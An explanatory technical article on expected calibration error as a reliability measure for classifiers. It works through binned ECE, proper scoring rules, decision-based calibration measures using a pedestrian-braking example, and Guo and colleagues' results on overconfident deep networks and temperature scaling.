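# Expected calibration error as a measure of reliability for classifiers in self-driving and video surveillance

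## What calibration error measures and how it is computed

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probabilities a classifier gives its answers and how often those answers are right. It ranges from 0 to 1, with 0 the best possible value. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a self-driving car, it might label part of a camera image as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; in video surveillance, it might label a frame as containing a weapon or not. The classifier gives each label a probability, and labels given a probability of 95% should be right about 95 times in 100. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) counts ECE among the most widely used measures of its kind.

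The probability matters because other parts of a system act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) describes a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and other obstructions. When the network cannot tell with confidence whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. This works only if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low and rarely wrong when its confidence is high.

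### Confidence and perfect calibration

For every input, a classifier with K classes produces a probability vector: K numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Take (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here vehicle, and that largest probability, 0.7, is the classifier's confidence. Confidence cannot fall below 1/K, because K numbers that are all smaller than 1/K cannot add up to 1. With two classes it runs from 0.5 to 1, and with ten classes from 0.1 to 1. (*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* puts the floor at 0.5 for any number of classes, which is a slip.)

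Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and P̂ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every confidence } p.$$

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of its predictions made with confidence p are correct. It is overconfident at level p if its accuracy on those predictions is lower than p, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. The same classifier can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

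A single prediction cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but that over a long run it should rain on about 80% of days with that forecast. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so a classifier that is calibrated on one collection may not be on another.

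### Calibrated and useless

Calibration is also separate from the ability to tell one case from another. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) consider a weather forecaster who announces the same probability of rain every day, equal to the long-run share of rainy days (the base rate). This forecaster is well calibrated because the announced probability matches the frequency of rain, but is "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

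*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a starker example, in which rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who gives 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who gives 50% every day. Forecasts of 75% on odd days and 25% on even days separate wet days from dry ones perfectly but are badly calibrated, because it rains on all of the 75% days. Forecasts can therefore have either property without the other. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, so a low calibration error is poor evidence of expertise.

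A classifier can have zero calibration error and never detect a pedestrian. If pedestrians appear in 5% of a car's images, a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" with 95% confidence is right on 95% of the images, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

### From the definition to a number

The condition for perfect calibration gives a natural measure of how badly a classifier violates it. At each level of confidence, take the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, then average over the confidences that the classifier actually produces:

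$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\Big[\,\big|\,P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\,\big|\,\Big].$$

This is the population version, which assumes an unlimited supply of cases. Nobody can compute it exactly from a finite test set. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and one lone prediction at 0.9137 is simply right or wrong. The usual way out is to pool predictions with similar confidence:

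1. Run the classifier on N labelled examples that played no part in its training. For each one, record the confidence and whether the predicted class was right.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, often ten or so of equal width, and sort the predictions into them. The predictions in one interval form a bin, $B_m$.
3. In each bin, compute the accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$.
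4. Take the absolute difference between the two, multiply it by the bin's share of all predictions, and add up the results.

As a formula, with $|B_m|$ for the number of predictions in a bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to call expected calibration error the "estimated" calibration error, which is fair because it is estimated from a sample and changes with the choice of bins.

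Pooling of this sort is at least a century old. The survey reprints a 1920 table in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%. DeGroot and Fienberg developed much of the formal theory in the early 1980s. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) is the paper usually cited for the name and formula of ECE, although the same three researchers had already defined the measure in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. Their version was for two-class problems. It used ten bins and compared the predicted probability of the positive class with the fraction of positives. Guo and colleagues instead applied the formula to the confidence of the predicted class, which made it usable with any number of classes. From here on, ECE refers to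 this version.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, and they fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.010 |
| 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | +0.07 | 0.049 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.064, so confidence differs from accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average. Roughly three quarters of that comes from the top bin, where the gap is 0.07. The classifier made 70 mistakes in that bin's 700 predictions, while its mean confidence of 0.97 implied about 21.

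A reliability diagram plots the same table, with each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis and its mean confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, as in the two upper bins here, and points above it mean underconfidence. (The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), by Wang, reverses these two meanings by mistake.) The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so many researchers print a histogram of the confidences next to it.

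### The worst bin and the average gap

Two other summaries come from the same table. The first is the maximum calibration error, the largest absolute gap in any bin:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The maximum error in the example is 0.07. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk applications, where the worst case may matter more than the average, but it ignores bin size. If the example included one more prediction, a wrong one with confidence 0.85 that sits alone in its bin, the maximum error would rise from 0.07 to 0.85. ECE has the opposite weakness, since the same mistake would add less than 0.001 to it. Neither number is entirely adequate for someone worried about rare, confident and very serious mistakes.

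The other summary is the average gap, which is mean confidence over the whole test set minus overall accuracy. It keeps its sign and requires no bins. In the example, mean confidence is 0.884 and accuracy is 0.830 (830 correct predictions out of 1,000), so the average gap is +0.054. The plus sign means the classifier is overconfident on average.

That is smaller than the ECE of 0.064, and it could not have been larger. The average gap is the weighted sum of the bins' signed gaps, while ECE is the weighted sum of their absolute values. The absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values:

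$$\Big|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big|.$$

The average gap and ECE have the same magnitude only when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign. Here the lowest bin is underconfident, so its 0.005 is subtracted from the other bins' total in the average gap but added to it in ECE. This makes ECE larger by twice that amount, 0.010.

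Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel completely in the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7. Mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 0.75, so the average gap is zero. With each half in its own bin, the ECE is 0.2, and the classifier is overconfident in the predictions that users would be most inclined to trust. The absolute value of the average gap is the ECE with a single bin, and merging bins cannot increase ECE. A large average gap is therefore good evidence of miscalibration on the test set, while a small one is weak evidence of calibration.

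### The predicted class and all the others

This form of ECE uses only the largest probability in the vector. Suppose a classifier outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian on each of 100 images, of which 60 show vehicles, 10 cyclists and 30 pedestrians. The predicted class is always vehicle, and confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. ECE is therefore zero, even though pedestrians are three times as common as their predicted probability of 0.1 implies.

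Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three definitions of calibration for this reason:

- Predicted-class calibration (they call it confidence calibration) concerns only the largest probability.
- Class-by-class calibration applies to each class separately: among all the inputs that receive probability 0.1 for pedestrian, 10% should show one.
- Full calibration applies to the whole vector: among all inputs that receive (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three classes should occur in those proportions.

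Full calibration implies the other two. A classifier that is calibrated class by class is usually also calibrated for its predicted class, though the survey includes a small counterexample. Researchers measure class-by-class calibration by computing a binned error for each class and averaging over the classes. On the 100 images above, the three errors are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.13. Full calibration is much harder to measure because bins would have to cover every combination of probabilities, and with many classes most of those bins would be empty.

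Even with only two classes, the first of the three definitions seems weaker than the others, at least when predictions of both classes share a bin, as they do in ECE. The survey describes the three as equivalent for two classes. Suppose a classifier answers "no pedestrian" with confidence 0.9 on 100 images and is right on 80, and answers "pedestrian" with confidence 0.9 on another 100 and is right on all of them. The shared bin has 180 correct answers out of 200, an accuracy of 0.9, so ECE is zero. But 20 of the images labelled "no pedestrian" contain a pedestrian, twice the 10 implied by a confidence of 0.9. The original two-class formula of Naeini and colleagues puts the two kinds of answer into different bins and gives 0.1. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as "ECE" for the same two-class problem, which matters for a detector when one kind of mistake does much more harm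 than the other.

### Scores that also reward telling cases apart

ECE does not measure whether a classifier can separate one case from another, so researchers often report it with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each prediction once the true class is known. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher one. ECE does not single out the true probabilities in this way, because forecasting the base rate for every case also brings it to zero.

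The two common examples, the Brier score and log loss, are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability s, it is (1 − s)² if the event occurs and s² if it does not, averaged over all cases. With several classes, one adds up the squares over the classes, a convention that doubles the score in the two-class case. An example shows why the score is proper. If an event's true probability is 0.9, the expected score is 0.9(1 − s)² + 0.1s², which is smallest when s is 0.9. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it has no upper limit, so a single case in which the classifier gave the true class probability zero makes the average infinite.

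The Brier score also splits neatly into two parts. Group the cases by forecast, and let $\bar{a}(c)$ be the frequency of the event among cases with forecast c. Then, averaging over all cases,

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\text{mean of } (c - \bar{a}(c))^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{mean of } \bar{a}(c)\,(1 - \bar{a}(c))}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration part resembles ECE but uses squares instead of absolute values. Refinement is the variance left inside the groups, and it is small when each group contains nearly all events or nearly all non-events. In Foster and Hart's example of alternating weather, the forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25, all of it refinement. The 75% and 25% forecasts score 0.0625, all of it calibration. The miscalibrated forecasts' score is a quarter of the calibrated ones', and since lower is better, this is surely the right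 ranking. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every strictly proper score, including log loss, splits in the same way.

We can use the 1,000 predictions from earlier to compare the classifier with two other versions of it. The base-rate version always gives the classifier's overall accuracy, 0.83, as its confidence, and the corrected version gives each bin's true accuracy. The event being predicted is "the predicted class was right", and we assume for simplicity that every prediction by the original classifier has exactly the mean confidence of its bin.

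| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.55, 0.75, 0.97) | 0.064 | 0.133 | 0.456 |
| Always 0.83 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.456 |
| Corrected (0.60, 0.70, 0.90) | 0 | 0.129 | 0.417 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, although only the corrected version gives lower confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score ranks the base-rate version last. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.004 of the original's Brier score of 0.133, because squaring reduces a gap of 0.07 to 0.0049. Log loss penalizes the original's overconfidence much more heavily. The 70 mistakes made at confidence 0.97 account for more than half of the original's total log loss, enough to raise it to the level of the base-rate version's.

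Silva Filho and colleagues recommend using ECE together with proper scoring rules, and the table illustrates why. Their recommendation leaves open which rule to use, and the two rules penalize confident mistakes by different amounts. *Proper Calibeating* offers a principled way to choose, because every decision under uncertainty generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss from the action that looked best given the forecast. Under that rule, the calibration part is exactly the regret, which is the extra loss from acting on the stated probabilities instead of the true frequencies.

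## A pedestrian classifier that decides whether to brake

Suppose a car's classifier gives each camera image a probability p that a pedestrian is in the way, and the car then either brakes or drives on. Braking when nobody is in the way does 1 unit of harm, driving on when a pedestrian is in the way does 1,000, and the other two outcomes do none. These numbers are invented and a real car has more than two options, but the example is enough to show how a calibration error leads to harm.

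If a fraction q of a group of images contains a pedestrian, braking for the whole group gives an average loss of 1 − q per image, and driving on gives an average loss of 1,000q. Braking gives the smaller loss when 1,000q is more than 1 − q, which means q is above the threshold t = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Since q is unknown, the car uses p instead and brakes when p is above t.

This rule does not use the predicted class. At p = 0.002, the classifier predicts "no pedestrian" with 99.8% confidence, but the car should still brake.

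### Regret and its bound

Regret is the extra cost of the car's action compared with the best action given the true frequency. It leaves out unavoidable costs. If q is 0.0005, driving on costs 0.5 per image on average, but braking would cost almost 1, so driving on has zero regret.

The cost of driving on minus the cost of braking is

$$1{,}000q - (1 - q) = 1{,}001q - 1 = 1{,}001\,(q - t).$$

If p and q are on the same side of t, the car picks the cheaper action and has no regret. If they are on opposite sides, it picks the dearer one, and its regret is the size of this difference:

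$$\text{regret} = \begin{cases} 1{,}001\,|q - t| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } p \text{ and } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When t lies between p and q, it can't be further from q than p is. So regret is at most 1,001 × |q − p| in every case. Averaging over all images, with q(p) for the true frequency of pedestrians among images given probability p,

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; 1{,}001 \times \mathbb{E}\,\big|q(p) - p\big|.$$

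The expectation on the right is the calibration error of the pedestrian probability. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove the same inequality for any pair of costs. They scale the two costs to add up to 1, so their version has no factor of 1,001. Converting back to the original units restores the factor.

The bound depends on the error of the pedestrian probability, which can differ from ECE computed from the confidence of the predicted class. In the earlier example of 200 images with two kinds of answer in one bin, ECE was zero while the error of the pedestrian probability was 0.1. Binning can also hide errors in the pedestrian probability itself. With ten bins of equal width, every probability from 0 to 0.1 falls into one bin, which also contains the car's threshold. Suppose half the images get p = 0.0005, the other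 half get p = 0.0045, and pedestrians appear in 0.25% of both halves. The bin's mean probability equals its pedestrian frequency, so the binned error is zero. But the car doesn't brake for the first half, and its regret there is 1.5 per image.

### An error of 0.01

If the classifier's pedestrian probability has a calibration error of 0.01, the bound allows an average regret of 10 per decision. A car that ignores the classifier and always brakes has an average loss below 1 per decision, so the bound does not show that using the classifier is any better. The calibration error would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to guarantee a regret below 1.

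A plausible classifier can easily come close to this bound. If a classifier gives every image p = 0.0009 and pedestrians appear in 1.09% of them, its calibration error is 0.01. The car never brakes, and its average loss is 10.9 per decision, compared with 0.99 if it always braked.

The size of the gap between p and q also says little about the regret in any particular group of images:

| Stated probability | True frequency | Gap | Car's action | Cheaper action | Regret per decision |
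|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | drives on | brake | 4.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | brakes | drive on | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | brakes | brake | 0 |

The group in the top row is the dangerous one. It would add only 0.0045 to the calibration error if it made up the whole test set, and 0.00045 if it made up a tenth, yet it causes a loss of about 4 per decision. The group in the bottom row has a gap 67 times as large but does no harm, at least for this car.

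The middle row has the same gap as the top one with the sign reversed. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, point out that overconfidence can lead to harmful errors and underconfidence can prevent useful actions. In the braking case, a probability that is too high can add at most 1 to the loss per decision, while one that is too low can add up to 1,000. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap, so it can't distinguish probabilities that are too high from those that are too low.

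### One set of probabilities for many users

The main argument for calibrating the classifier, rather than training it directly for the braking decision, is that several systems often use the same probabilities. A dashboard warning might also use the pedestrian probability but count a missed pedestrian as only 20 times worse than a false alarm. Its threshold would be 1/21, or about 0.048. If the probabilities are calibrated, the warning and the brakes can each apply their own threshold, and the classifier doesn't have to be retrained when the relative severity of the errors changes.

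Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, split this benefit of perfect calibration into two guarantees, which hold for every user whatever the costs:

- No surprises: the average loss is what the user would expect from the stated probabilities.
- No regrets: no other way of turning the stated probabilities into actions would have done better on average.

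Neither holds in the top row of the table. An engineer who trusts p = 0.0005 expects a loss of 0.5 per image from driving on. The actual loss is 5 per image, and braking would have reduced it to about 1.

A good score on a single proper scoring rule doesn't offer this protection. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) give an example in *U-Calibration* in which an event happens half the time. A forecaster who always announces either 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.2. Announcing the base rate of 0.5 every time scores 0.25, which is worse. But someone who bets on each outcome at 9-to-1 stakes, so that it pays to bet on the event whenever its probability is above 0.1, earns 0.3 per round by following the forecaster and 0.4 by following the base rate. At the car's stakes, the forecaster's confident mistakes would lead to an average loss of 100.1 per decision, against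 0.5 for always braking. The paper proves that every bounded proper scoring rule has this weakness, whereas a low calibration error limits the regret of all users with bounded payoffs.

Calibration has an advantage when nobody knows who will use the probabilities or for what. But expected calibration error weights errors by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. The universal guarantee holds only after scaling the stakes, so when the stakes are 1,000 to 1, even a small calibration error can do a lot of harm.

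One response is to measure calibration only on the cases that matter. Kirchenbauer, Oaks and Heim (2022), in *What Is Your Metric Telling You?*, propose selecting test cases either by their true label, such as all images labelled "pedestrian", or by the classifier's output. Selecting by label can make a perfectly calibrated classifier appear miscalibrated. If a classifier gives p = 0.6 to 100 images and 60 of them show pedestrians, it is perfectly calibrated on the 100. On the 60 alone, the error is 0.4, because every image selected shows a pedestrian. A number computed this way is closer to a detection rate than to a calibration error. Selecting by output avoids this problem, and for the braking decision the natural choice is every image with p below 1/1,001, where the car drives on.

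### Measures built on decisions

Since 2023, several groups have built the user's loss into the measure itself. They mostly assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so for the car we divide the losses by 1,000 and then multiply the result by 1,000. The measures differ mainly in what they compare the forecasts with.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare them with the base rate. Write ℓ(p, y) for a user's loss when the forecast is p and the outcome is y, and β for the base rate. The U-calibration error is the largest total loss that any user suffers from trusting the forecasts instead of β:

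$$\max_{\ell}\; \sum_{i}\big[\ell(p_i, y_i) - \ell(\beta, y_i)\big].$$

The maximum is over all proper scoring rules with values between −1 and 1. Checking one simple family of these rules, each of which corresponds to a choice between two actions at some threshold, gives the maximum to within a factor of two.

If the base rate is above 1/1,001, a car that trusts it always brakes. Requiring a low enough U-calibration error would therefore rule out the classifier whose average loss was 10.9 per decision. But a classifier can have zero U-calibration error and still be miscalibrated. The earlier rain forecasts of 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones are an example, because no user does worse with them than with a constant 50%.

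Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a stricter comparison, with the same forecasts after correction. Their calibration decision loss (CDL) is the most that any user could gain, on average, if someone replaced every stated probability with the true frequency:

$$\mathrm{CDL} = \max_{\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p, y) - \ell(q(p), y)\big].$$

With the car's costs as ℓ, the expectation is exactly the average regret from before, divided by 1,000. CDL is zero only under perfect calibration, and Hu and Wu show that

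$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{CDL} \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{ECE},$$

where ECE is the error of the event's probability. An ECE of 0.01 therefore puts the loss of the worst-placed user, at stakes of 1,000, somewhere between 0.1 and 20 per decision. That is a wide range.

Their paper argues that ECE usually overstates the loss. In one example, half the forecasts of rain are 0.4 with a true frequency of 0.2, and the other half are 0.6 with a true frequency of 0.8. ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least half loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would change no decision. A user loses only from groups whose p and q lie on opposite sides of that user's threshold. If there are 100 equally large groups with forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a gap of 0.1 in each, only about a fifth are close enough to a threshold of 0.5 for the gap to change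 a decision. This is reassuring for most users but much less so for the car, because most of a road classifier's pedestrian probabilities may well lie close to zero, where the car's threshold is.

Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error, which looks at ranges of probability instead of single values:

$$\sup_{\text{intervals } I}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p \in I\}\big]\Big|.$$

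The cutoff error is the largest mismatch between predicted and actual events in any range of stated probabilities, as a share of all cases. A user could gain at most twice this error from any correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order. For the braking decision, such a correction amounts to moving the threshold. Keeping the order is a sensible restriction, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. But the cutoff error never exceeds ECE, so it doesn't help with rare, dangerous groups. If the dangerous group from the table is a tenth of the test set and everything else is calibrated, the cutoff error is 0.00045, the same as ECE.

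Forecasts can be numerically close to calibrated and still lead to bad decisions. Rossellini and colleagues describe an event with a base rate of 0.75 and forecasts slightly above 0.75 whenever it won't happen and slightly below whenever it will. Moving every forecast by a tiny amount to 0.75 would make them perfectly calibrated, yet a user with a threshold of 0.75 gets every decision wrong. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) partly fixes this with an algorithm that adjusts the forecasts before anyone uses them. If the original forecasts are at an average distance ε from calibrated ones, the decision loss after adjustment, relative to those calibrated forecasts, is of order √ε, and no adjustment can do better in general. The square root matters at high stakes because an ε of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, or about 10 per decision for the car, ignoring constants.

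### How many images it takes

A measure is only useful if it can be estimated, and estimating CDL from a sample can go badly wrong. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu et al., 2026) gives an example with perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The forecasts in any finite sample are all different, so with hindsight one can "correct" each of them to the outcome that followed. The sample's CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero.

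There are two ways round this. One is to allow fewer corrections, as the cutoff error does. Gopalan and colleagues work out which families of corrections make estimation possible. Order-preserving corrections and some more flexible ones do, but the family of all smooth corrections is too large. The other way is to change how people use the forecasts, as Bairaktari and colleagues do with their soft-binned CDL. It rounds each probability at random to a neighbouring multiple of 1/m, computes an approximate CDL that allows for gaps up to 1/m, and picks m so that the result is about as large as 1/m. If users round in the same way before acting, their regret is at most four times the measure, whatever their costs (again scaled to lie between 0 and 1).

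In the paper's experiments, the soft-binned measure still tracked regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts, but the cutoff error did not. The paper also suggests that order-preserving corrections miss systematic overconfidence. This seems mistaken, because pulling all probabilities towards the middle can reduce overconfidence without changing their order.

For the car, always braking costs at most 0.001 on the scaled range, so an estimate needs an error well below that to be of any use. The paper's error rates for calibrated forecasts give a rough idea of the number of images T needed to get the error down to 0.001, with unknown constants set to 1:

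| Measure | Corrections allowed | Error with T images | T for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | any | does not shrink | no number is enough |
| Binned ECE | any, if users round | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1 billion |
| Cutoff calibration error | order-preserving | $T^{-1/2}$ | 1 million |
| Soft-binned CDL | any, if users round | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ | 400 million |

The soft-binned measure has a clear theoretical advantage over binned ECE, but at these stakes the logarithmic factor cancels most of it. Rounding with m = 64 also turns a stated probability of 0.0005 into 0 about 97% of the time and into 1/64 otherwise, so the car would brake at random for about 3% of such images. The guarantee of four times the measure is better than always braking only if the measure is below 0.00025.

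ECE itself is no easier to estimate. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem that no estimator of the squared version of ECE can be accurate for every possible distribution of the data, even with unlimited test cases. Their alternative, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the n predictions by stated probability and multiplies the error of each one by the error of the next:

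$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1}).$$

Neighbours have almost the same stated probability, and usually almost the same true frequency, so on average each product is close to the squared gap. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true average squared gap. It can fall far below it only if the gap fluctuates very rapidly as p changes, which is reportedly rare in practice. But squaring makes the car's problem harder to see, since a gap of 0.0045 becomes about 0.00002.

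An engineer who already knows the loss from each kind of error can skip most of this analysis, because the universal measures are meant for users whose losses are unknown. They can simply run the braking rule on test images, add up the losses from its decisions, and compare the total with that of always braking. Even this takes a lot of data. Among images where the car would drive on, they need about 3,000 in a row without a pedestrian to say with 95% confidence that the pedestrian frequency is below 1/1,001. This limits only the average frequency over those images, and a small group of them could still have a much higher one.

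## A 110-layer image network that was too confident

The calibration errors in the braking example were invented, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported real ones in 2017, some much larger than 0.01. Its main example uses CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in 100 classes such as bicycle, bus and otter. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 45,000 of the photographs, kept 5,000 for tuning (the validation set) and tested on the other 10,000.

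One network was a 110-layer ResNet, a design in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. Another was a five-layer LeNet, a design from 1998. With 15 bins, the results on the test pictures were:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Largest gap in a bin | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 55.1% | 4.85% | 10.25% | 1.66 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 72.2% | 16.53% | 35.5% | 1.50 |

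The ResNet was right far more often, but its ECE was more than three times as high. Its log loss was still lower, so the overconfident network ranks higher under this proper scoring rule even before any correction.

Almost all of the calibration error seems to have been overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72% for another network from the same experiments, a Wide ResNet. That 15-point gap equals the Wide ResNet's ECE of 15.0%, which can only happen if practically no bin was underconfident.

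### Depth, width, normalization and weight decay

LeNet and the ResNet differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to explain much. Guo and colleagues therefore also changed one setting at a time, again on CIFAR-100:

- They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer. ECE grew substantially with depth.
- They added filters to a 14-layer ResNet, and ECE grew with width too.
- They trained a six-layer network with and without batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers during training. ECE was worse with it, although accuracy was slightly better.
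- They varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the 110-layer ResNet. More of it kept lowering ECE well past the point where accuracy was best.

The paper says it "cannot claim causality" and leaves the reasons to future work. This is perhaps a little too cautious, because changing one setting at a time is decent evidence that the setting affects ECE in these networks, though it doesn't explain how.

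### Why confidence keeps rising

The explanation that Guo and colleagues do offer depends on how a network produces its probabilities. The last layer gives each class a raw number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of (2, 1, 0) for vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the predicted class stays the same but the confidence rises. The log loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14 if the image shows a vehicle, but rises from 1.41 to 2.14 if it shows a cyclist.

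Training adjusts the weights to reduce log loss on the training images. Once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, larger logits reduce the loss on nearly every image, so training keeps raising confidence. A bigger network can raise it further. The network still makes mistakes on new images, so larger logits can increase the loss there. If 72% of the new images with these logits show vehicles and 28% show cyclists, doubling the logits raises the average loss slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70. On a training set without mistakes, the same change cuts the loss by about two thirds.

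The paper's training curves fit this account. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the test log loss got worse, so the network was choosing classes more accurately but its probabilities were becoming less reliable. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the validation loss into calibration and refinement parts. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the two parts were lowest at different points in training. Engineers commonly stop training when the total loss is lowest, which is best for neither part. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when refinement is best and correcting the calibration afterwards.

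### Temperature scaling

The correction that Guo and colleagues recommend is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. To choose T, one runs the trained network on the validation set and finds the value with the lowest log loss. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't change the network's weights.

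Suppose a two-class network gives half of the validation images logits of (2.2, 0) and the other half (4.4, 0), with the accuracies below.

| Logits | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0) | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| (4.4, 0) | 90% | 99% | 90% |

At T = 2, confidence equals accuracy in both halves, so ECE falls from about 12% to zero. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is also lowest at T = 2, and the fitting procedure would give that value.

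Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and its log loss from 1.50 to 1.04. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced a 152-layer ResNet's ECE from 5.48% to 1.86%. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces temperature scaling's single number with a full linear transformation of the logits, raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. It has about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-100, and there were only 5,000 validation images to fit them.

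On a collection of car photographs, histogram binning reached an ECE of 1.74%, against 2.35% for temperature scaling, although the paper states that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, which can change the predicted class, and it raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's error rate from 27.8% to 34.8%. Temperature scaling left the error rate unchanged because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the classes in the same order.

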